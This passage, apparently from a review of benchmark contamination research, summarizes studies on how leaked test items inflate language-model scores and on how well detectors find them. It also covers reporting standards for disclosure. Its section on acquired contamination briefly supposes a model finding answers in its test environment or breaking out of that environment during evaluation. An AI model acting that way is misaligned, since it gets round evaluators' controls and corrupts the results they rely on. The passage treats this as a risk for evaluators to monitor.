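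The gains persisted after rewording, but this is also less informative than it looks, because the key and the correct choice stayed the same in all three wordings. A model could look up the fact by its key however the task was phrased, whereas ordinary test questions have no such key.

### Copies of MATH in pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a real benchmark, the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. They kept the total amount of training text at 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of copies.

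With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training data, far more than one would expect from an accidental leak.

The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. None of the models for which they report results on this test solved more than two of the 5,000 altered problems (0.04%). They conclude that the models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. But the clean models also solved almost none of the altered problems, so these models probably weren't able to use a partly remembered solution.

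In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) got the opposite result with larger models. They fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions and used another 100 for comparison. Relative to the comparison questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. This fits the earlier finding that training on reworded items raises scores on the originals.

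Two of these four models could already solve nearly half of such questions, and all four saw the leaked items in fine-tuning, at the end of their training. Either difference from Schaeffer and colleagues' set-up could explain why the gains carried over to paraphrases, and neither experiment separates their effects. The researchers estimate that 76% of the gain carried over, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A tester comparing the original questions with paraphrases would have seen a gap of only 6 points. For capable models, this comparison may therefore miss most of the inflation.

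### One copy and the "irreducible error"

Schaeffer and colleagues also make a striking claim about a single copy of the test. They fitted a curve, called a scaling law, to the models' loss on the MATH test:

loss = E + K × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and E, K and α are fitted numbers. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the "irreducible error". For models trained on clean data, E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. If the curve holds at any scale, no amount of clean training would match the effect of one copy, so the researchers say that contamination can buy more than an "infinite" amount of computation.

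This error is irreducible only for a particular kind of training data. A loss of 3.594 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 2.7% on average (a geometric mean). Current models very probably do better on problems they have never seen, because they train on far more mathematics. The estimate of E also comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to results from only five model sizes, with one training run each. A model trained on a copy of the test would learn the style of competition solutions along with the answers, which may explain part of the fall in loss.

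Models that saw one copy had a lower loss but still solved almost no problems. The result suggests that a single copy leaves a trace in a small model's loss, which is useful when looking for exposure, but it doesn't show that one copy inflates a benchmark score.

### Temperature and answer length

To get a MATH problem right from memory, a model has to reproduce a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long. Suppose it gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 99%. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so it recites the whole solution. At temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Its chance of reciting the whole solution is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for a solution of 100 tokens, and 2% for one of 400.

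Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set, and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens.

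With enough copies of the test questions and solutions in the training data, the model becomes more certain the further it gets into a solution. If its certainty grows quickly enough, its chance of reproducing the whole solution levels off above zero instead of shrinking with every token, so it can reproduce even long solutions. The researchers call this "deterministic lock-in".

Two testers could therefore measure very different score inflation in the same model if one used temperature 0 and the other used temperature 1. The researchers describe high temperature as a "truth serum", but it is a crude remedy because it also lowers scores that don't come from memorization.

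### Multiple-choice tests and forgetting

On multiple-choice tests, a few copies are enough to raise the score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text that contained questions from seven such benchmarks. They randomly assigned questions to appear 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, and held back 10,000 for comparison. They first removed near-duplicates, since a held-back question with a twin in the training data would not be a clean comparison. With 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the models got these percentages right:

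| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions added 6 to 16 points in Bordt and colleagues' tests, whereas ten copies added almost nothing on MATH. Differences in model size may explain part of the gap, but the form of the answer probably matters more. In Bordt and colleagues' tests, the model only has to give the right ending a higher probability than a few wrong ones, and a small change in probability can be enough.

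The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a rule for using computation efficiently, named after the Chinchilla model. Developers now often train on much more text, which dilutes the leaked questions. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the recommended amount, 12 copies added 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, the gain was too small to detect.

Models also forget test questions they have trained on. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early, when the model had trained on between one and two times the recommended amount of text, and then continued with clean data. After a further 100 tokens per parameter, even questions that had appeared 144 times no longer gave the model a measurable advantage. The clean text had to be new, because when the model repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage was gone.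 *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that also found forgetting, with smaller differences in loss.

The researchers found a similar effect in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through training raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks showed no significant inflation, and scores on the other two were still about 2 points too high.

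One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − (learning rate × decay setting). With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, that factor is 0.99997, so about 5% of an early update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps. In the 124-million-parameter model, contamination faded faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the text from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the text from the first 10%. These estimates are speculative because nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as Llama 3 405B, and the researchers had to assume its decay setting.

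### How later training can bring the gains back

A score gain from contamination that fades during pretraining may return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both groups further on clean practice questions, through either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. In all but one of the cases they report, the contaminated models then outscored the clean ones by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was 4 points.

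GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so the difference between two independent scores can have a standard error of up to 1.9 points, and most of these gaps would be weak evidence on their own. The repeated pattern is more convincing, and it suggests that an evaluation right after pretraining can miss contamination that will matter in the finished model.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on two other tests, HumanEval and GSMPlus. The researchers interpret this as a real gain in ability, but that is doubtful for GSMPlus because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals may help a model answer them.

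A model can forget part of a memorized test during fine-tuning and still keep an advantage over a model that never saw the test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems raised the test loss of models that had seen more than ten copies of the test. This is compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones.

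### Model size and timing

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted translation tests into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. When the training data contained both the original sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Gains on the leaked tests were up to 26 points bigger than gains on the following year's tests, which the models had not seen, so a general improvement in translation can't explain most of the increase.

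Leaked test data also had little effect if the model could not use it. Training on only the original sentences or only the translations produced small and inconsistent gains. For Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data, even 100 copies of the full test did not meaningfully inflate scores.

The factor of 2.5 does not isolate the effect of size. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is 325 tokens per parameter for the smaller model but about 41 for the larger, so the larger one had less opportunity to forget. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, when all the models trained on 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies grew from 5 points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the gain levelled off at about 16 points for the two largest sizes.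 Developers usually train larger models on more text, so inflation may grow more slowly with size than the translation experiment suggests.

The ratio of text to parameters also helps to reconcile the findings on forgetting. In the 8-billion-parameter translation model, an early leak of 100 copies raised the German–English score by about 70 BLEU points, and about 40 points of that gain remained after some 100,000 more steps. But even after the earliest leak, the model trained on only about 28 more tokens per parameter, while Bordt and colleagues' small model had forgotten everything after 100 tokens per parameter.

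Both groups found that copies spread evenly through training inflate the final score more than copies concentrated at any one point. Since developers usually shuffle their data, an even spread is probably the most realistic case for a test that appears on many web pages.

### Why no fixed correction works

Across these experiments, a handful of copies of the test questions raised scores by anywhere from an undetectable amount to 20 points, depending on the model's size, the amount of other training text, when the copies appeared and the kind of answer. Exposure can also lower a score. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions from ARC that ended with a line such as "Answer: A". Their test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option, not its letter, and the model had learned to favour whichever option came first. Accuracy on the leaked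 questions fell by 22 points relative to unleaked ones. When the leaked questions ended with the text of the right answer instead, accuracy rose by 49 points.

Testers have no standard number of points to subtract from a contaminated score. Removing the leaked items doesn't necessarily give the right score either. Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy questions, of which a model would get 80% right, and 30 hard ones, of which it would get 20% right. Its clean score would be 62%. If the hard questions leak and the model memorizes all of them, it scores 86%. Dropping the hard questions gives 80%, which is still 18 points too high.

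Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test items in the training data on purpose, at known rates. The planted items show how a memorized item looks in the model's log probabilities, and so let the developer estimate the probability m that the model has memorized any other item. A second estimate, c, is the probability that the model would have got the item right anyway. Each item then counts as

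m × c + (1 − m) × (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong).

In the example, the leaked questions have an m of 1 and a c of 0.2, so they contribute 6 correct answers instead of 30, and the score returns to 62%.

To test such corrections, Wei and colleagues used the models from *Hubble* (2025), which come in pairs trained with and without inserted test items, so the clean score is known. This combined estimate was often the most accurate in their simulations. About ten planted items were enough to calibrate a simple estimate of m, but estimating c took much more data. The method works best where contamination is heaviest. Simple scores such as the loss and Min-K% identified items with 64 or more copies almost perfectly, but their AUROC was only 52–56% for items with a single copy. Even a developer who planted test items would therefore struggle to correct the score for a question that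 leaked once.

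## How often contamination detectors are right

Researchers can measure how often a detector is right by running it on models whose training data they know. Zarzecki and colleagues did this for three of the methods described earlier: dataset inference, the variant that generates its own comparison set, and CoDeC. They tested 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including the Pythia and OLMo 2 families and models specialized in medicine or Polish. Sorting their 335 verdicts, of which 201 (60%) were correct, by the true answer shows which mistakes each method made:

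| Method | Data the model had trained on: detected | Data it had not trained on: cleared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 23 of 48 | 82 of 96 | 105 of 144 |
| Variant with generated comparison set | 1 of 19 | 24 of 28 | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 25 of 48 | 46 of 96 | 71 of 144 |

In 220 of the 335 cases, the model had not trained on the data, so always answering "not trained on it" would have been right 66% of the time. Dataset inference was the only method that did better than this rule on its own cases. It was right in 73% of them, while the rule would have been right in 67%. CoDeC's inconclusive scores are counted as errors.

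### Comparison sets that differ in content

Dataset inference assumes that the two sets of text it compares differ only in whether the model was trained on them. That assumption was fairly safe for the Pythia models, because the Pile's training text and held-back text come from the same sources. The method was right in 28 of 32 tests on these models, and all four errors were failures to detect training on one collection of web pages.

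Few benchmarks come with a matching unseen set, so the researchers compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP. Dataset inference flagged all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. The researchers suggest that the method picked up differences in difficulty, style or construction between the training and test questions. All 14 of its false alarms came from comparing a training set with a held-out set. An auditor who did not know OLMo 2's training data could not have told the correct alarms from the false ones.

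A classifier that reads only the text, with no access to the audited model, can reveal some mismatched comparisons. If it can separate the seen texts from the unseen ones, a contamination detector might be relying on the same differences in the text. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran this check on six set-ups in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and the classifier had an AUROC of about 95% in every one. A classifier's failure to separate the sets is weaker evidence than its success, because the sets may differ in difficulty without differing in word choice.

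### Too few items

Most benchmarks are too small to train a good generator for the variant of dataset inference that relies on generated text. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the generated text was so unlike the original that a classifier could separate the two from the text alone, with an AUROC of 79–90%. Adding the audited model's scores barely improved the separation. The method detected none of the 16 cases in which a Pythia model had trained on the data, and it raised four false alarms. GSM8K's test set was too small to try the method on.

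Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the Pythia tests with text from a generator trained on more data, nearly all of each dataset. This lowered the text-only AUROC to 51–57% and raised the number of correct verdicts from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method produced no false alarms but still missed nine of the 16 true cases.

Ordinary dataset inference also did badly on small datasets. On Polish fine-tuning data, with roughly 1,150 or 1,600 examples on each side of the comparison, it detected only one of the 12 cases in which a model had trained on the data. In tests on seven medical models that had trained on questions from both MedQA and MedMCQA, it missed MedQA for all seven and MedMCQA for three.

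### Training questions or test questions

Developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training questions but not on its test questions, and CoDeC often fails to distinguish between the two. On the Pile, it gave scores above its 80% warning level both to text the Pythia models had trained on and to text held out of their training.

CoDeC's scores varied with model size. For GSM8K's training questions, it gave the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model a score of 86%, the 7-billion model 56% and the 13-billion model 17%, although all three had trained on those questions.

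Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC only to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers. They tried this on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data are not public. Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the others, and it was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. The agreement between the two methods supports this inference, but the low CoDeC scores add little, because the largest OLMo 2 model also had a low score on questions it had seen.

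### Verdicts on single items

Detectors that judge one item at a time do even worse on pretraining data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind the methods, including that a model gives seen text a higher probability than unseen text and that it can recite what it has seen. It concluded that six of these assumptions can often fail. The other two are that a model can fill in an item's key details and that its answers get worse when the item changes. Both have requirements so specific that they are hard to test.

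Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions, using up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each dataset. On pretraining data from Pythia and OLMo 2, the detectors performed about as well as guessing. On fine-tuning data, the results ranged from guessing to an AUROC of 99.4% on one medical dataset. They suggest that pretraining leaves a weaker trace of each text because its datasets, and the batches a model learns from at each step, are much larger.

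They also paired seen texts on one subject with unseen texts on another. The AUROC then depended mainly on which subject was easier to predict. The detector looked excellent when the seen texts were easier and did worse than guessing when they were harder.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) controlled for such differences more strictly by matching seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They also discarded any unseen text if at least 20% of its 13-grams appeared in OLMo 2's training data. The best average AUROC among 18 methods was 68%, which two methods reached. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares a text's loss with how far a compression program can shrink the text. Self-Critique, which had averaged 64–70% in its developers' experiments, averaged 47%.

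Without the matching, some AUROCs changed by as much as 42 points, some rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of a score based on loss alone rose by 29 points, while the compression method's fell by 31. A researcher who used unmatched texts could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about which method was better.

GSM8K was an exception. The eight most effective methods averaged 88% on its questions, compared with 57% on the mathematical web pages. A text-only classifier scored 52%, so an obvious difference in wording cannot explain the result. The number of copies doesn't explain it either, since each GSM8K question appeared about six times in the training data, while texts from a general web collection appeared about nine times and were much harder to detect. A detector's results on ordinary text are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work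 on a particular benchmark.

The Poisoned Chalice competition set the same task for computer code. Its organisers, Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, gave entrants files labelled by whether the StarCoder2 models had trained on them (*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, 2026). They then ran the entries on new files and on a second model, Mellum, that the entrants had not had access to. The report includes only two submitted methods. The winner, SERSEM, gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and text strings, and also uses the model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 77% on StarCoder2-3B and 75% on Mellum, while the other methods scored between 56% and 61%.

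SERSEM's lead may overstate how well it detects exposure because of how the organizers chose the files. To remove differences in vocabulary, they trained a text-only classifier and kept only the files it misclassified. Reversing the classifier's answers would therefore sort those files perfectly. Entrants had labelled files to learn from, so SERSEM may have learned part of this reversed pattern.

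Another detector for code examines the programs a model writes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*Keep Evaluation Fair*, 2026) fine-tune a stand-in model on half of a benchmark, then train a classifier to distinguish its programs for problems it has seen from its programs for those it hasn't. The classifier identified over 65% of 108 problems known to be in StarCoder-7B's training data. Its usefulness depends on how many unseen problems it would also flag.

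Asking a model to complete a test question also produces false alarms, especially if little of the question is left to complete. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models given the first 80% of mathematics problems they had not seen completed 8.6% of them word for word, though this rate comes from only 60 problems. The paper recommends giving at most 60% of the text and leaving at least 15 words. The baker question used earlier has only 18 words, so it is too short to test this way. The method also misses cases, since some models recited almost nothing even though they were fine-tuned from base models that recited many problems.

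Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later reinforcement learning can weaken the signals that detectors use.

### The smallest exposure a test can detect

A test that finds nothing may have examined a clean benchmark, or it may have been too weak to detect the contamination. Shihab and colleagues show how to calculate what a test could have detected. Suppose a model has seen a fraction a of a benchmark's items, and the tester gives each of m items a suspicion score. How differently the model treats seen items is measured by the score's efficacy:

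e = |mean score of seen items − mean score of clean items|/standard deviation of clean items' scores.

Only a fraction a of the items were seen, so exposure moves the benchmark's average score by a × e standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 1/√m standard deviations. The shift is therefore

a × e × √m

standard errors. To limit false positives to 5%, the tester raises an alarm only if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean level. For the average to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold, or 2.486 in total. The smallest fraction the test can reliably detect is then

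a = 2.486/(e√m).

With e = 0.5 and 500 items, the smallest detectable fraction is 2.486/(0.5 × 22.4), or about 22%. If the model had seen 10% of the items, the test would miss the contamination about 70% of the time. Detecting 5% exposure would take (2.486/(0.05 × 0.5))², or nearly 10,000 items. Because of the square root, halving the detectable fraction requires four times as many items.

If the scores of seen and clean items follow bell curves of equal width, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 64%, and most methods in *OLMo-Detect* scored lower. In the earlier invented example, exposure lowered an item's loss by 0.05 and the standard deviation was 0.50, so the efficacy was 0.1. A test of 500 such items would have less than 80% power even if the model had seen all of them.

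The formula also assumes that the tester knows the average score of clean items exactly, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from a sample. If that sample has 250 items, the limit for a 500-item benchmark rises from 22% to 39%. Even with an unlimited number of benchmark items, the limit would not fall below 31%.

A better detector can raise e, but only up to a limit set by how differently the model responds to seen and clean items overall. Shihab and colleagues call this limit ρ and prove that when a × ρ × √m is close to zero, no test based on the same responses can do much better than guessing.

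### Why small tests need simulation

The formula was too optimistic for small samples. Shihab and colleagues split collections of articles at random and continued training small language models on one half, so they knew which articles each model had seen. They then used the formula to calculate how many articles they needed to test to detect 20% exposure. Nine of their 12 set-ups passed the checks for a fair comparison. In those nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 articles and predicted 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%.

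Errors in estimating e do not seem to be the main cause, since e changed little between the two halves of the data in the researchers' earlier trials. They suspect that averages of so few scores do not follow a bell curve closely enough, and that their permutation test is stricter than the formula assumes. They did not test these explanations separately.

The formula was more accurate for larger samples. In three runs where it estimated that 208 to 371 items were needed, the actual number was within a factor of two of the estimate. It is a reasonable rough guide for a 500-item benchmark, though the true limit is probably somewhat higher than 22%.

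To fix this, Shihab and colleagues simulate the test before running it. The tester starts with the suspicion scores of items known to be seen or clean. A program repeatedly uses these scores to build simulated benchmarks of m items, 20% of them seen, and runs the actual permutation test on each. The estimated power is the share of these benchmarks that the test flags. The program raises m until the power reaches 80% even under pessimistic assumptions about the scores, then checks the result on scores it has not used. If the check fails, it tries 1.5m items and then 2m.

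In eight of the nine set-ups, this procedure gave sample sizes between 30 and 120 articles, and the resulting tests had 79–92% power. They typically used about a third more articles than necessary. In the ninth set-up, the procedure gave no recommended sample size. The formula had given 22 articles for that set-up, and a test of that size had 1% power.

The simulations used models with at most 410 million parameters, trained on the seen articles just before the test. The researchers have not yet checked whether their theory predicts the failures that Zarzecki and colleagues found, or whether it works on current large models. They also derived a lower bound that needs fewer assumptions on the fraction of items seen, but it was always zero in tests with 512 items.

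### How the form of a leak affects power

A test that can detect exact copies may still miss other leaks. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on text that included four copies each of up to 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and held back other questions for comparison. They repeated this with five random seeds, each time also training a matching model without the questions, so they could subtract any difference between the two groups that existed without the leak.

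| What the model saw | Extra gap between seen and held-back questions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

With these gaps as e in the formula, a tester would need about twice as many items to detect paraphrases as to detect exact copies, and about five times as many to detect shuffled questions. Exposure to the answers alone had no measurable effect, since the difference seen in the contaminated models also appeared in the matching clean models.

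The ordering was the same for all five seeds, but the relative sizes of the gaps are less certain because the model saw fewer leaked items in the paraphrase condition. Only 138 questions had an acceptable paraphrase.

### Reporting that a test found nothing

A result of "no contamination found" means little unless the tester reports the test's power. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends presenting such a result as limited by the method and the tester's access, not as evidence of clean training data. A more useful report would state that a test of 500 items had an 80% chance of detecting verbatim exposure if the model had seen at least 22% of them. Readers could then see that 50 leaked items could easily have gone unnoticed. The survey also recommends that auditors record the kind of contamination they looked for, the data they used to calibrate the detector,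 its false alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

Outsiders who test a closed model usually have no items known to be in its training data, so they can't measure e. They can still report the smallest detectable fraction for several plausible values of e. For 500 items, it is about 44% if e is 0.25, 22% if e is 0.5 and 11% if e is 1. If they have no evidence for which value is realistic, a negative result can't rule out that the model was trained on nearly half of the test.

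## What developers disclose and how warnings are given

Most people who read a benchmark score can't run the tests described so far, so they depend on what the developer or evaluator publishes about contamination. To find out how much is published, Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents: 12 system cards (which developers publish with new models), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators.

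They pre-registered the audit, publishing their predictions and rules before anyone began coding. Two coders who had not helped design the study worked separately, following a manual. For the first capability score in each document's text, they judged whether the document gave full, partial or no information on eight points. Both coders excluded three documents, so the rates below cover 38. The agreement figures come from 29 documents that the coders had not discussed before coding.

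| Information about the score | Full | Full or partial | Coders gave the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups of items | 39% | 58% | 45% |
| Test budget: harness, limits, attempts | 13% | 92% | 48% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% |
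| Whether new items can be generated | 11% | 50% | 59% |

No document covered all five routes. The 5% for acquired contamination is one of the 21 documents in which the model could access anything outside its own weights, and only one of the two coders had included that document.

### How far to trust these rates

Two coders who mark almost everything as absent will often agree by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for this:

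κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Observed and chance agreement both include some credit for neighbouring codes, such as "partial" and "full". Averaged over the eight points, observed agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693, which gives a kappa of about 0.21. Kappa for individual points ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder recoded five documents, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the low agreement between coders.

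Some of the low kappa values are harmless. Kappa for derivative contamination was 0.00 even though the coders agreed on 79% of documents, because nearly every code was "absent" and chance would have produced most of the agreement. The disputes about subgroup scores and acquired contamination are more serious. Depending on which coder's judgments are used, 14% to 51% of documents fully report subgroup scores, and 0% to 45% fully report controls on acquired contamination. Ten of the 18 remaining disputes about acquired contamination were about whether this route of contamination applied to the test.

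The 13% for test budgets depends on a judgment about what counts as identifying a harness. One coder thought that 11 documents identified one, and the other disagreed. One of the study's authors settled the disputes by rating all 11 as partial. Even without these disputes, the 95% confidence interval for five documents out of 38 would be roughly 6% to 27%. The finding that no document covers all five routes is much more reliable, because derivative contamination stays at 0% whichever coder was right.

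None of the 12 system cards gave full information on any of the eight points, and none mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score that the coders examined. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would report test budgets more often than benchmark papers, but none of the cards did, compared with 21% of the papers. The cards may still discuss contamination in connection with other scores, because a card may report dozens and the coders ignored notes about any but the first.

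### A disclosure form for one score

Angulo and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a score attach a form with four fields. The form is attached to the score, not the benchmark, because acquired contamination can differ from run to run. Whoever publishes the score marks each of the five routes as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

A reporter who enters "unknown" needs to say whether the fact is unverifiable, was not assessed, or is known but confidential. Without the "unknown" option, an outsider testing a closed model would have to leave the field blank or claim knowledge that only the developer has. But reporters can usually check for distributional and acquired contamination without the developer's help, so "unknown" in those fields often means that the reporter did not check.

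Suppose an outside evaluator tests a closed model on 400 private questions that describe contract disputes and ask how the court ruled. The model can read files in its test environment but has no internet access, and it answers 288 questions correctly, or 72%. The form for this invented score could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata (subgroups) | Grouping fixed before scoring. Common disputes: 80% of 250 (95% interval 75–85%). Rare disputes: 59% of 150 (51–67%) |
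| Test budget | Public harness, version 2.1; at most 50,000 tokens per question; one attempt, which counts as the answer |
| Direct | Controlled: the questions have never been public |
| Derivative | Not controlled: the questions draw on public court filings |
| Temporal | Unknown, unverifiable: the rulings came after the developer's stated training cutoff, which outsiders can't check |
| Distributional | Unknown, not assessed: no altered versions of the questions |
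| Acquired | Unknown, not assessed: internet off and transcripts reviewed, but no monitoring for a breakout |
| Regeneration | Fixed set; no published procedure for writing new questions |

Under the form's rules, the entry for acquired contamination is "controlled" only if the evaluator has dealt with answers left in the test environment, answers on the web and a possible breakout from the environment. Nothing reliably prevents a breakout, so the evaluator must at least have monitored for one from outside. The rule is easy to misapply. In a sample record in the paper, the entry is "controlled" although there was no such monitoring, and the researchers point out that their rule changes it to "unknown".

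A program that comes with the form flags weak entries like that one, but it can't check whether an entry is true. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators fill in the form consistently or whether readers understand it. The coders disagreed about when the acquired route applies, so evaluators may too. The researchers wrote the stricter rules after seeing those disagreements but have not tested them.

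### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

The form leaves many details of how a test was run to an older standard, STREAM. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give, among other things, the number of items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. No criterion concerns contamination, so a report could meet all 28 without showing whether the model had seen the questions.

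When information is too sensitive to publish, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) recommends that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for contamination. A developer that won't release its training data could let an outside body search it for the test and publish the result.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They did not check whether a second reader would have given the same marks. The low agreement in the later audit shows that this is a concern.

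*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published results into a database and marks what is missing, rather than asking developers to fill in another form. The cards show whether a reader has the settings needed to repeat a test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree. The framework includes contamination in one group of items, under decisions made before the test runs, which fits poorly with cases where a model finds answers during the run.

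The database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature, which can greatly change how much a memorized test inflates a score, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party reported results. The outside parties disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers disclosed none.

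These figures describe the database, which may lack settings that a developer reported in a PDF. The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had none, even if its makers had published documentation.

Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party, so readers can rarely check a developer's figure against another. Where different organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and published papers often don't either. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

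### Warnings in practice

The mildest warning is a note beside the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes one for ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of new papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026, the month of its training cutoff. Anthropic says the model's training data may include some of the abstracts, that it has not checked, and that "some contamination cannot be ruled out".

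The note is candid, but its mild wording understates the problem. The model led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points, or little more than two problems, so a few abstracts in the training data could account for the whole lead. The entry on the proposed form would be "unknown, not assessed", although Anthropic has the training data and could have searched it for the 49 abstracts.

Disclosure also varies within the same card. Anthropic explains that DeepSWE, a programming test, uses tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, and it prints the blocklist it used when the model took Humanity's Last Exam with tools. But it reports a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro without discussing memorization, although OpenAI's probe had found some contamination in that benchmark.

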